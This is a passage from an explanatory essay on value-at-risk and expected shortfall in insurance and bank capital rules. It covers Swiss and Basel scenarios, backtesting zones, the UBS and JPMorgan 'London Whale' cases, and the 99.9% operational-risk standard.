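ES meets all four, but VaR can fail the last, as in the earlier example of two AI models. The same figures apply to a lender who makes two independent loans, each with a 0.4% chance of losing 100 in the year. Compare this with a lender who puts the whole 200 into one loan with the same chance of failure:

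| Portfolio | 99.5% VaR | 99.5% ES |
|---|---|---|
| One loan of 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Two independent loans of 100 | 100 | about 100 |
| One loan of 200 | 0 | 160 |

VaR ranks the portfolio of the lender who spreads the money as the riskier of the two, while ES ranks it as the safer. A lender could also exploit VaR by setting up 100 subsidiaries, each holding one loan of 100. No subsidiary would need any capital, yet in about a third of years at least one would make a loss. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) explains that a rule that rewards companies for splitting up gives them an incentive to do so.

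*Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* observes that textbooks usually illustrate VaR with normal distributions, for which it is subadditive, and so lead readers to think it always is. Acerbi and Tasche considered non-coherent risk measures as useless and dangerous as non-coherent measures of temperature. Their claim is too strong for a portfolio whose losses are roughly normal, but much more persuasive for rare, large losses like those in the loan example.

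Rau-Bredow (2019), in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, disputes subadditivity as a requirement, arguing that bank mergers can create extra risk. Suppose two banks have capital of 100 each, and one of them loses 250. If they are separate, that bank fails and the other's depositors are safe. If they have merged, the uncovered loss falls from 150 to 50, but their joint capital of 200 is still too small, so all the depositors are exposed. Subadditivity therefore better suits a regulator who cares about the total uncovered loss than one who cares about how far a failure spreads.

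### Adding scenarios to the model

ES takes account of extreme losses only if the modelled distribution contains them. The office's standard model for investments assumed that market movements follow a normal distribution, which the Swiss Federal Office of Private Insurance acknowledged was often untrue in depressed markets. A model that described the tail better would, it thought, be too complicated. It instead prescribed a set of scenarios and asked each insurer to add others that reflected its own risks. The 2006 list included:

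| Scenario | Yearly probability | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 1% | Influenza kills 42,000 people in Switzerland, and many share prices fall by 25% or 50% |
| Industrial accident | 0.5% | A chemical factory explodes and releases toxic gas |
| Financial distress | 0.5% | Shares and property lose 30%, interest rates rise by three percentage points, and a quarter of customers cancel |
| Deflation | 0.1% | Interest rates drop to prescribed low values |
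| Past market crises | 0.1% each | One of six crises happens again, such as the 1987 crash |

The insurer adds a scenario to the target capital calculation only if its model does not already cover the risk. Accident insurers, for example, had to estimate their losses from a panic in a stadium holding 10,000 people, but this did not affect their target capital because the model already allowed for accidents whose cost the whole market would share. A crash involving a bus with 50 employees of one company did affect it, because a single insurer might cover everyone on board.

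For each scenario j, the insurer estimates an extra loss cⱼ. If F₀(x) is the modelled probability that the loss in a normal year is x or less, the combined distribution is

F(x) = p₀F₀(x) + p₁F₀(x − c₁) + … + pₘF₀(x − cₘ)

Here p₁ to pₘ are the scenario probabilities and p₀ is the probability that none occurs. The formula assumes that at most one scenario occurs each year. It also assumes that a scenario shifts the distribution by a fixed amount without changing its shape, an assumption the Federal Office of Private Insurance conceded is not always valid.

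Suppose an insurer's losses in a normal year follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 30. Adding one scenario with a probability of 0.5% gives:

| Extra loss in the scenario | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|
| No scenario | 70 | 80 |
| 100 | 75 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 77 | 543 |

Making the scenario ten times as costly barely changes VaR but multiplies ES by almost six. However, ES depends heavily on the scenario's probability, which somebody had to choose. If that probability were 0.25% instead of 0.5%, the ES in the last row would be about 312. The office gave a repeat of each past market crisis a probability of 0.1%, although all six had occurred between 1987 and 2000. The figure may be low partly to avoid double counting, since the investment model also covers market falls, but it is hard to see how data could establish it.

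The office set no capital charge for fraud, system errors or political risk, because there was too little data and a charge "would be too arbitrary". It treated these risks qualitatively instead. Insurers completed a yearly self-assessment of how they managed them, and a poor result could lead to closer supervision.

### Both measures on the same insurers

About 45 insurers, including all the large Swiss ones, tried out the rule in 2005. FINMA's *Swiss Solvency Test* (2006), a preliminary analysis, compares the two measures using results from about two-thirds of those insurers. On a weighted average, the 99% ES was about 10% higher than the 99.5% VaR (13% for property and casualty insurers and 9% for life insurers). For the median company, the ES equalled a 99.63% VaR, or a loss exceeded about once in 270 years. The highest equivalent for any company was a 99.73% VaR, or a loss exceeded about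 once in 370 years.

The Swiss rule was therefore slightly stricter for most of these insurers, despite its lower quantile level. In many cases the scenarios made a larger difference, adding between 5% and 50% to ES. This seemed too high to the regulator, which planned to adjust some of the scenarios.

Both figures come from the same model, so if the modeller has left out a catastrophe, neither includes it. A 10% difference between them therefore does not show that losses beyond the quantile are unimportant. If the model assumes normally distributed losses with an average of zero, the 99% ES is only about 3.5% above the 99.5% VaR, however widely the losses vary.

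Boonen (2017), in *Solvency II solvency capital requirement for life insurance companies*, found the same pattern for a hypothetical insurer with 100,000 life annuity customers. The insurer held a quarter of its assets in shares and the rest in bonds, and the calculation covered shares, interest rates and longevity (the risk that customers live longer than expected). The 99.5% VaR gave a capital requirement of about 23.2% of liabilities, and ES gave the same total at 98.78%. Moving to a 99% ES would therefore have raised the requirement. At the two matching levels, the shock to share prices was 51.66% under VaR and 51.69% under ES.

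Boonen then replaced the assumed distributions for interest rates and longevity with the changes observed in the data. This almost doubled the longevity charge and cut the interest rate charge by 13%. For this insurer, the choice of distribution mattered far more than the choice between VaR and ES.

Boonen cites a finding by Koch-Medina and Munari that ES does not protect policyholders sufficiently. If half of the worst 1% of years bring a loss of 20 and the other half a loss of 140, the ES is 80. An insurer with capital of 80 would still fail in one year out of 200, when the loss is 140. The milder losses lower the average, but they don't help customers in the years when the insurer fails.

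### Sensitivity to the largest losses

Because ES depends on the size of extreme losses, one unusual observation can change it a lot. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, used 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio from the bank Société Générale. The 99% VaR was $8.887 million and the 99% ES was $9.291 million. They then added one more loss and varied its size. A new loss of $20 million raises ES by about 12%, and one of $100 million would roughly double it. VaR moves only from the eleventh-largest of the original losses to the tenth-largest, however large the new loss is.

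They prove more generally that any subadditive measure in the broad class they study loses robustness when an analyst estimates it directly from past losses. This is compatible with the Swiss office's remark that ES is more stable, because "stable" can mean two things. A small change in a probability can make VaR jump, as the loan example suggests, whereas ES changes gradually. But a large change in the size of one loss can move ES without limit.

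Which kind of stability matters depends on the unusual observation. The regulator would prefer a measure that hardly responds to a typing error, but such a measure is dangerous if the observation is the first record of a new kind of disaster. Robustness also depends on the method of estimation. An analyst who fits a normal distribution with an average of zero calculates either VaR or ES by multiplying the estimated standard deviation by a constant. One enormous loss then raises both by the same percentage, so VaR loses its robustness.

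Firms also respond to the measure a regulator chooses. The Fields Institute's *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, an abstract for a mathematical talk, reports that for many simple problems, minimising VaR generally leads to positions that are not robust, while minimising ES generally leads to robust ones. An insurer could sell cover with an estimated 0.4% chance of costing it 1,000. The 99.5% VaR is zero, which makes the contract look attractive, but if the true probability is 0.6%, the VaR is 1,000. The 99.5% ES would be 800 on the original estimate and 1,000 on the corrected one, so the error would matter much less.

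A harder problem for ES is that it can be infinite. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than x is 1/x, for any x above 1. The 99% VaR is 100, but the average loss beyond it is infinite, because each tenfold range of losses (100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, and so on) adds the same amount to the average. Boonen calls an infinite value useless for practical purposes. A sample of past losses would not reveal the problem, since its average is always finite. Capping the loss makes ES finite, but the result then depends on the cap. In this example, a cap of one million gives an ES of about 1,020, and a cap of one billion gives about 1,710. Still, an infinite ES is useful as a warning that no amount of capital would cover the average bad year, which VaR does not show.

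### Scoring and testing the forecasts

A supervisor can use a scoring rule to compare how well two models forecast risk. The rule gives each forecast a penalty once the loss is known. A measure is elicitable if, under some scoring rule, forecasting the measure's true value always gives the lowest expected penalty. For the 99% VaR, one such rule sets a penalty of 99 for each unit by which the loss exceeds the forecast, and 1 for each unit by which it falls short.

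Gneiting showed in 2011 that ES has no such rule. Wang's *Robustness issues on risk measures* includes this result among the academic arguments about backtesting. An example shows why no such rule exists. In one kind of year, the loss is certain to be 10. In another, there is a 0.5% chance of losing 20 and otherwise no loss. The 99% ES is 10 in both. If a coin toss decides which kind of year occurs, the worst 1% of outcomes consists of 0.25% with a loss of 20 and 0.75% with a loss of 10, so the ES is 12.5. But a scoring rule that favoured a forecast of 10 in each kind of year would also favour 10 for the coin toss, instead of the correct 12.5.

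Wang, in *Robustness of risk measures in aggregation*, lists several papers that took up the problem. In one of them, Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting explain that ES is elicitable together with VaR. The forecaster reports v for the VaR and e for the ES, and a suitable penalty for a loss of L, where e is positive, is

(1/e) × [v + max(L − v, 0)/(1 − p)] + ln e

The average of the expression in square brackets is lowest when v is the true VaR, where it equals the true ES. For any v, the best choice of e is the average of that expression. The true VaR and ES together therefore get the lowest expected penalty. A supervisor can compare ES forecasts this way if each comes with a VaR forecast.

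Checking a single model does not require elicitability. Acerbi and Székely proposed backtests for ES in 2014. One of them divides each loss beyond the forecast VaR by the forecast ES and adds up the results. Over 1,000 periods at 99%, the total should be about 10. If losses exceed VaR as often as expected but those losses average twice the forecast ES, the total will be about 20.

These methods make ES testable in principle, but they don't make up for the lack of data under an annual rule. As with the European rule, 20 years of results would probably include no loss beyond the VaR, so the supervisor would have no losses to compare with the forecast average.

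## Bank trading rules: a quantile that was tested every day

A bank's trading desk revalues most of its holdings at each day's prices, so it finds out every evening whether its losses stayed within the quantile, while an insurer finds out once a year. Supervisors can therefore count how often losses exceed VaR, and since the late 1990s they have tied banks' capital requirements partly to that count.

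The rule came from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors whose members write its standards into their national laws. Its earlier standards mainly covered the risk that borrowers would not repay. An amendment in 1996 added the risk of losses from changes in market prices, and let banks choose between a standard method and their internal models. US regulators adopted it that September, according to the OCC's *Bulletin 1996-49* (1996).

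### Three times a ten-day loss

The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) sets out the calculation. Every day, the bank's model had to produce a 99% VaR for a price shock equivalent to ten trading days, using at least a year of past data. The capital charge was the larger of

- the previous day's VaR
- 3 × the average daily VaR over the past 60 business days

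A bank with an average VaR of $20 million would therefore need $60 million, unless its latest VaR was higher. The ten-day horizon allowed for losses that build up over more than one day. Banks could calculate a one-day VaR and multiply it by √10, or about 3.16. This shortcut works if daily price changes are independent and normally distributed with constant volatility.

Many banks thought a multiplier of three was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need none. The Committee answered that capital had to cover losses over a long bad period, and that the models had known weaknesses. Large price movements are more common than under a normal distribution, volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and no model adequately captures exceptional events. The Committee concluded that three was "appropriate and reasonable", but did not derive the figure from a target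 probability of failure.

GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* defends the multiplier for its simplicity, since supervisors do not have to check an elaborate model of events that nobody has yet observed. It also compares the multiplier with the practice of some banks, which scaled VaR up to a longer period. A year contains about 25 ten-day periods, so scaling a ten-day VaR to a year would imply a multiplier of √25, or five.

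The 99% was a setting in the calculation, and the multiplier makes it hard to say what quantile the capital covered. That depends on the tail of the loss distribution, which the Committee did not claim to know. If ten-day losses follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the chance of losing more than three times the 99% VaR is less than one in 100 billion. If instead the chance of a loss greater than x falls in proportion to 1/x³ in the tail, a loss three times as large is 27 times less likely, so the chance is 1% divided by 27, or about one in 2,700. With 25 ten-day periods a year, that is roughly once a century.

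### Green, yellow and red

The multiplier rose if a model performed badly. Under the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), banks compared each day's trading result with the VaR from the evening before, and a loss greater than VaR was recorded as an exception. Every quarter, they counted the exceptions over the past 12 months, or about 250 trading days. An accurate 99% model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average over that period.

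This backtest uses a one-day VaR, although the capital charge uses a ten-day one, because a desk's portfolio can change a great deal in ten days. Even the one-day comparison is imperfect, because trades made after the VaR calculation add losses that the model isn't meant to predict, and fee income can hide the model's errors. The Committee urged banks to run the test on both their actual results and the results they would have had if they had left the previous evening's positions unchanged.

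The number of exceptions determines the zone and, in general, the multiplier:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

The increases in the multiplier are meant to bring a faulty model's coverage back up to 99%. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98% of outcomes. For a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is about 1.14 times the 98% VaR, so the multiplier of three should rise by about 14%, or roughly 0.4. The Committee recognised that a distribution with a heavier tail might require a larger increase.

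A supervisor who rejects models with too many exceptions will make two kinds of error. Some accurate models will fail through bad luck, and some inaccurate ones will pass. The Committee calculated the chances of both, assuming that each day is independent of the others:

| Reject the model at | Accurate 99% model fails | Model that really covers 98% passes | 97% passes | 95% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
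| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.0% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

With a cut-off of five exceptions, the supervisor wrongly rejects about one accurate model in nine and accepts nearly half of the models that produce exceptions twice as often as they should. With a cut-off of ten, the supervisor almost never rejects an accurate model but accepts most models whose VaR covers losses on only 97% of days. The difference in coverage matters for capital because, under a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is nearly 25% larger than the 97% VaR.

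No single cut-off works well, so the Committee created the yellow zone. Supervisors should normally raise the multiplier for a bank in this zone unless the bank can show that its model is fundamentally sound, for example by explaining each exception or testing individual desks. The Committee did not want to penalise banks for bad luck, but it put the burden of proof on them. The increase is automatic in the red zone, with leniency allowed only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a sudden change in market conditions that causes many exceptions at once.

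Daily results give much stronger evidence than an insurer's single result a year. Over four years, or 1,000 trading days, a test that failed models with 15 or more exceptions would fail about 8% of accurate models and pass about 10% of models whose VaR covers losses on only 98% of days. But the backtest checks only the one-day 99% VaR. A model could pass every year and still be badly wrong about the much larger losses that the capital is supposed to absorb.

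### The record in 2007 and 2008

Exceptions jumped in the third quarter of 2007, when the market for US subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) broke down. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reported the counts for five banks. An accurate model would produce about 0.6 exceptions a quarter at 99% and about three at 95%:

| Bank | Quantile level | Exceptions in the quarter |
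|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 16 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 7 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 10 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 5 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3 |

Lehman's three exceptions were the number expected from an accurate model, yet Lehman went bankrupt a year later. Another Risk.net article, *Exceptions to the rule*, concludes from the crisis that exceptions could not predict which banks would fail or get into distress. A bank can fail because lenders withdraw their money, or because of assets that its trading VaR does not cover.

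The full-year figures were worse. In its annual report for 2008, UBS disclosed 29 exceptions in 2007 and 50 in 2008. Deutsche Bank had 12 and then 35. With 50 exceptions in about 250 days, UBS's 99% VaR covered only about 80% of days. All four counts fall in the red zone, where the multiplier is capped at four, so under the Committee's scale 50 exceptions led to the same increase as ten would have.

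UBS's earlier record was suspicious too, because it had no exceptions from 1999 until the third quarter of 2007. Over the roughly 2,000 trading days from 1999 to 2006, an accurate 99% model would produce about 20 exceptions, and the chance of it producing none is 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. UBS's VaR had almost certainly been too high for years, but the backtest penalises only too many exceptions, so a count of zero put the bank in the green zone.

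Large US banks showed a similar pattern. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found that their VaR figures were too conservative before and after the crisis, but that exceptions during the crisis were excessive and clustered. The clustering matters because the Committee's table assumes that exceptions on different days are independent. An earlier version, *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014), compared the banks' figures with those from GARCH models, which raise their estimate of volatility soon after large price movements. The GARCH models had fewer exceptions during the crisis, and those exceptions did not cluster. Part of the problem was therefore that the banks' models reacted slowly to changes in volatility, and the banks could have improved them without giving up VaR.

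UBS's model applied the price changes of the past five years to the bank's current positions, and UBS acknowledged that this method responds slowly to a sudden rise in volatility. Markets had been calm in the five years before mid-2007.

However, UBS's largest losses came from positions that added very little to its VaR. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) investigates why UBS had to write down about $42.8 billion by mid-2008. About half of this came from "super senior" slices of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of mortgage securities and similar debt. Other investors in a bundle absorb the first losses, so the holder of the super senior slice loses money only once those investors' stakes are gone. The slices were rated AAA, the top credit rating, and UBS kept about $50 billion of them.

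UBS regarded these holdings as neutral for VaR, so they did not appear in key internal risk reports and needed very little regulatory capital. Most business lines also had no limit on the holdings' face value. Where UBS had bought protection, its reports left the position out altogether, even if the protection covered only the first 2–4% of losses. UBS also ran stress tests, but it based them on historical statistics and discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic.

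The group's average ten-day VaR in 2007 was 509 million Swiss francs. Three times that is about 1.5 billion, a small fraction of the write-downs. The losses built up over many months instead of ten days, but multiplying the VaR by five to cover a whole year would still give only about 2.5 billion.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had deliberately ignored or concealed the danger. The managers trusted the risk controls, which relied on the credit rating. The supervisors did not foresee the danger either. In January 2008, UBS removed its illiquid mortgage positions from VaR and limited their volume directly. The 50 exceptions that year therefore came from the rest of the portfolio.

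Defenders of VaR reply that managers mistook it for a worst case. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision wrote in 1996 that even an accurate model would not cover every outcome, and a daily 99% VaR implies larger losses on two or three trading days a year. The consultancy DMRRA lists a 2013 essay whose title describes VaR as a valuable tool "that was greatly oversold". Their argument is a good answer to the complaint that losses exceeded VaR, but it does not explain why they did so on 50 days in a year, and it does little to address a $50 billion holding with almost no VaR.

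### When everyone follows the same rule

Well before the crisis, *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) raised a more fundamental objection. It warned that risk models treat market volatility like the weather, which a forecast does not change. But volatility comes partly from the decisions of traders, who act on the forecasts.

Suppose a bank must keep its one-day 99% VaR below €24 million and holds €1 billion of shares, whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%. Under a normal distribution, the VaR is

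2.33 × 1% × €1 billion ≈ €23 million

If markets become turbulent and the estimated standard deviation doubles, so does the VaR, and the bank has to sell about half its shares. A single bank can do this without much effect on the price. But if many banks hold similar shares and use similar models, they all try to sell at once. The price falls further, estimated volatility rises again, and the banks have to sell more, so a rule that is sensible for each bank deepens the fall when many banks follow it.

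The rule also removes potential buyers. Firms that are more willing to take risks could otherwise buy when others have to sell, but under the rule they may be at their own limits. In simulations that Daníelsson and colleagues describe, VaR regulation lowered prices and made shares harder to sell after a shock, and it could cause the breakdown of a market that would otherwise have kept working.

Their historical examples are weaker evidence. In October 1998 the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days, as many investors who had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets abandoned the same trade. In the crash of 1987, institutions that used the same hedging strategy all tried to sell futures contracts at once. Both show that similar strategies can amplify a fall, but not that a regulator's VaR rule caused one.

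The crisis of 2007 supports the general argument more than the specific one. UBS had expected to be able to sell its reserve of highly rated securities within a month at an acceptable price, but it couldn't once the market turned. A model based on calm years, when few holders needed to sell, could not have shown this. However, VaR limits did not force UBS to sell its super senior holdings, because those holdings had so little VaR. For these holdings, the rule failed because it did not restrain the bank before the crisis.

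Daníelsson and colleagues also questioned whether 99% was the right level. A loss that occurs about 2.5 times a year has little to do with the collapse of a banking system, which capital rules are meant to prevent. Because exceptions are common, a daily quantile is easy to test but provides little information about catastrophes. A regulator who moved to a much higher level would lose most of the evidence that makes the backtest useful.

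### Meeting a limit with a new model

Daníelsson and colleagues reported that commonly used methods could give value-at-risk estimates that differed by a factor of about five. A firm that exceeds its limit can therefore look for a model that gives a lower figure instead of selling some of its positions.

JPMorgan Chase did the latter in 2012. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the case in a 2013 report on the "London Whale", the nickname of a trader in the bank's Chief Investment Office. The office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In January 2012 the portfolio pushed the office over its VaR limit and the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank had set both limits itself. Senior executives temporarily raised the bank-wide limit to $140 million while the office waited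 for approval of a new VaR model.

The new model took effect at the end of January and cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach although the bank had not reduced the portfolio, which then grew rapidly. The portfolio eventually lost more than $6 billion. In May, the bank went back to the old model, which raised the office's reported average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

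JPMorgan's own inquiry found that staff had run the model through a series of spreadsheets, copying data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the estimated volatility. Staff had argued that the old model overstated the risk. This kind of change is difficult to police because a better model can legitimately produce a lower VaR. If the figure falls by half overnight while the positions stay the same, a supervisor can tell that at least one of the two models is badly wrong, but not which one.

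A backtest would eventually help to show which model was more accurate, but it needs months of results, and a trader can build up a large position in weeks. JPMorgan could have kept both models running and applied the limit to the higher figure until it had that evidence.

### The move to expected shortfall

Regulators first added to VaR and then decided to replace it. IFLR's *PRIMER*, a guide to market risk regulation, lists the faults they saw after the crisis. VaR did not properly reflect the tail, it assumed that a bank could sell any position within a fixed period, and the rules missed credit risk in trading portfolios. In 2009, interim measures known as Basel II.5 increased capital requirements and added a second VaR, calculated from a period of market stress.

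In January 2016 the Basel Committee published a new standard, which it revised in 2019. The standard requires banks that use internal models to calculate an ES at 97.5% instead of a VaR at 99%. The Swiss rule for insurers also uses ES.

The lower percentage is not a looser standard. In its 2013 proposal the Committee explained that a 97.5% ES captures about as much risk as a 99% VaR, and is generally more stable and often less sensitive to extreme observations than an ES at a higher level. For a normal distribution with an average of zero, the two are almost identical:

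| Tail of the loss distribution | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (in standard deviations) | 2.33 | 2.34 | 0.5% |
| Chance of exceeding x equal to 1/x³ | 4.64 | 5.13 | 10.5% |

The Committee thus kept capital roughly the same for ordinary portfolios and raised it for those with heavier tails. The lower quantile also leaves more data to average, since the worst 2.5% of 250 days is about six days and the worst 1% is only two or three. As with the 99.5% chosen for European insurers, the regulators started from a level they already accepted rather than calculating how much risk the public should bear.

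Two further changes deal with the calm data and the unsaleable assets of 2007. First, the bank must calibrate ES to the 12-month period that would have been worst for its current portfolio, looking back at least to 2007. Many current instruments have no prices from that far back, so the bank can use a smaller set of risk factors with a longer history and scale up the result:

ES = ES(small set, stress period) × ES(all factors, today) / ES(small set, today)

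If the three figures on the right are $30 million, $12 million and $10 million, the result is $36 million. The calculation assumes that the missing factors would have added the same proportion of risk in the stress period as they do today, which is hard to check.

The second change replaces the single ten-day period with liquidity horizons, which reflect how long a bank may need to sell or hedge a position in a stressed market. They range from ten days for large companies' share prices to 120 days for some kinds of credit. If a position depends only on a factor with a 40-day horizon, its ES is √(40/10) = 2 times its ten-day figure. At 120 days, the ratio is about 3.5. In return, the Committee lowered the basic multiplier from 3 to 1.5.

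Supervisors still backtest VaR. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that the Committee kept the bank-wide count of exceptions to 99% VaR and added tests for each trading desk. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at 99% in a year, or more than 30 at 97.5%, loses permission to use the internal model. ES now determines the capital, but the evidence for the model still comes largely from counting how often losses exceed a quantile.

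Some practitioners opposed the change. A 2015 column listed by DMRRA calls the replacement of VaR with ES "wrongheaded and potentially dangerous", though it mentions a possible benefit. Banks have mostly objected to the cost, and governments have worried about putting their own banks at a disadvantage. By the end of 2025, the EU had postponed its version twice, to January 2027. The UK planned to start at the same time but give banks with internal models another year. US regulators proposed a version in 2023 and went back to revise it after strong opposition from banks. At the end of 2025, nearly ten years after the Committee published the new standard, banks with internal models in all three places were still calculating their trading capital from a 99% VaR.

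## The bank rule for rare operational losses: a quantile that was abandoned

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. It includes fraud, computer breakdowns, lawsuits and fines. Under the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA) in the Basel II standard of 2004, a bank could use its own model to estimate the annual operational loss it would exceed in only one year in 1,000, and hold enough capital to cover that loss. The Basel Committee chose a much less extreme quantile for trading losses, one they would exceed two or three times a year even if the bank's model were accurate. In 2016 the Committee proposed abolishing the AMA.

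Banks had good reason to want such a figure. De Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan mention more than 100 losses of over $100 million each at financial institutions, from events such as insider fraud, accounting scandals and rogue trading. The simplest alternative under Basel II set capital at 15% of a bank's average gross income, regardless of how well the bank was run.

### Four kinds of evidence

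The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), a later edition of the rule, leaves the choice of model to the bank but prescribes four inputs:

- the bank's own losses over at least five years, or three when it first adopts the approach
- losses at other banks, from public reports or pooled industry data
- scenarios, in which experienced managers and risk specialists estimate plausible severe losses
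- indicators of the business environment and internal controls, such as staff screening and limits on access to computer systems

The rule states that a 99.9% estimate based mainly on past losses may be unreliable if the bank has had few losses and their distribution has a heavy tail. In that case, the bank can give more weight to scenarios and control indicators.

Most banks estimated how many losses occur in a year and, separately, how large a loss tends to be. A computer then simulated perhaps a million years, drawing a number of losses for each year and a size for each loss, and adding up the sizes. The 99.9% figure was the annual total exceeded in one of every 1,000 simulated years. A bank did this for each category of loss, such as external fraud in retail banking, and then had to add the categories' figures together unless its supervisor accepted its estimates of how the categories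 were correlated.

### The reasons for 99.9%

The only justification in the AMA rule for its 99.9% level is that it is comparable to the standard for credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives the reasons for that standard. At 99.9%, a bank would be expected to lose more than its capital once in 1,000 years on average. The note acknowledges that this "might seem rather high", but explains that some of the capital banks could count, called Tier 2, absorbs losses less well than the rest. The high level also protects against errors in the banks' own estimates and other uncertainties in the model.

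The Committee therefore used the quantile level to make up for low confidence in the estimates. A supervisor who would accept a 1-in-200 chance of ruin but distrusts the models might ask for 1 in 1,000. However, the note does not give the level the Committee would have chosen if it had trusted the estimates, or how large an error the extra margin covers. The approach is easier to defend for credit risk, where banks have records of many defaults. For operational risk, a higher level forces the bank to extrapolate further beyond its data, which increases the error that the higher level is supposed to cover.

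### One loss in 10,000

If single losses have a heavy tail, a disastrous year usually contains one enormous loss instead of many moderate ones. The single-loss approximation, which *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) sets out, makes use of this. If a bank has λ losses a year on average, then for high levels

annual VaR(p) ≈ the quantile of a single loss at level 1 − (1 − p)/λ

If a bank has ten losses a year and p is 99.9%, the level for a single loss is 1 − 0.001/10, or 99.99%. The bank has to know the size of loss that only one loss in 10,000 exceeds. Recording 10,000 losses would take 1,000 years, but *Practice Oriented and Monte Carlo Based Estimation of the Value-at-Risk* (Greselin, Piacenza and Zitikis, 2019) puts the available records at no more than 10 to 15 years.

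The bank must therefore assume a shape for the tail. A common choice is the Pareto distribution. If it starts at €1 million, the chance that a loss exceeds x million is 1/x^α. The tail index α determines how quickly large losses become rare, and a lower index means a heavier tail. The 99.9% figure for the year is then

€1 million × 10,000^(1/α)

| Tail index | Expected losses above €10 million in 30 years | Average time between losses above €100 million | 99.9% annual VaR |
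|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9 | 100 years | €464 million |
| 1.2 | 19 | 25 years | €2.15 billion |
| 1.0 | 30 | 10 years | €10 billion |

The approximation ignores the year's other losses, which would add about €30 million to the first figure. That is small compared with the effect of lowering the index from 1.5 to 1.0, which multiplies the requirement by more than 20. Switching to expected shortfall, as the Committee later did for trading, would not help, because that measure is infinite when the index is 1.0 or below.

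*Keep It Real* (2017) gives a formula for the standard error of the estimated index, which is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of losses. Suppose the true index is 1.2. After five years the bank has about 50 losses, and the standard error is 0.17. A range of two standard errors either side runs from 0.86 to 1.54, which puts the capital figure anywhere between €400 million and €44 billion. After 30 years and 300 losses, the range for capital is still about €1 billion to €5.9 billion. It would take nearly 200 years of losses to narrow that range until the top was only twice the bottom.

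Even these ranges understate the uncertainty, because they assume the tail is exactly Pareto from €1 million upwards. Most of the 300 losses are only a few million euros, while the capital figure concerns losses of hundreds of millions or billions. If the Pareto shape holds only above €10 million, the bank has only about 19 usable losses from 30 years. The standard error rises to 0.28, and indices of 1.0 and 1.5 are both plausible again. Collecting data for longer helps less than the formula implies, since a fraud from 30 years ago happened in a bank with different products, computers and legal duties.

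Embrechts, Furrer and Kaufmann, in *Quantifying Regulatory Capital for Operational Risk*, summarise simulations of how many losses an analyst needs to estimate the 99.9% quantile of a single loss acceptably. Under ideal conditions, with independent losses from an unchanging distribution, the analyst needed at least 667 losses at a tail index of 2 and 2,000 at an index of 1. The bank in the example needs the 99.99% quantile, which is harder to estimate. The standard methods also rely on the far tail settling into a Pareto-like shape. Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger found that for one distribution that others had proposed for operational losses, this happens so slowly that the estimated quantiles may be inaccurate.

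A bank could account for its uncertainty by averaging the loss distribution over all plausible parameter values, weighted by how well the data and expert opinion support them, as Shevchenko (2008) recommends in *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty*. If the bank in the example gives the three indices equal probability, the 99.9% figure is about €4 billion, nearly double the figure for the middle index. Shevchenko reports that banks commonly ignored this uncertainty and used a single best estimate. They had little incentive to account for it, because doing so would have raised the capital they had to hold.

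A supervisor also could not wait for breaches to reveal a bad model, because breaches at 99.9% should be even rarer than under the 99.5% rule for European insurers.

### Asking the experts

Scenarios were meant to fill gaps in the loss data. The rule suggests that experts could express their assessments as parameters of a loss distribution, which the bank should later compare with its actual losses. In the Pareto example, a single estimate determines the index. If the experts expect a loss above €100 million once in 100 years, the index is 1.5 and the bank needs €464 million. If they expect one every ten years, the index is 1.0 and the bank needs €10 billion. The chance that an expert with ten years at the bank has seen no such loss is 90% in the first case and still 37% in the second. Experts who estimate the risk of AI misuse face similar questions, with even fewer past losses to guide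 them.

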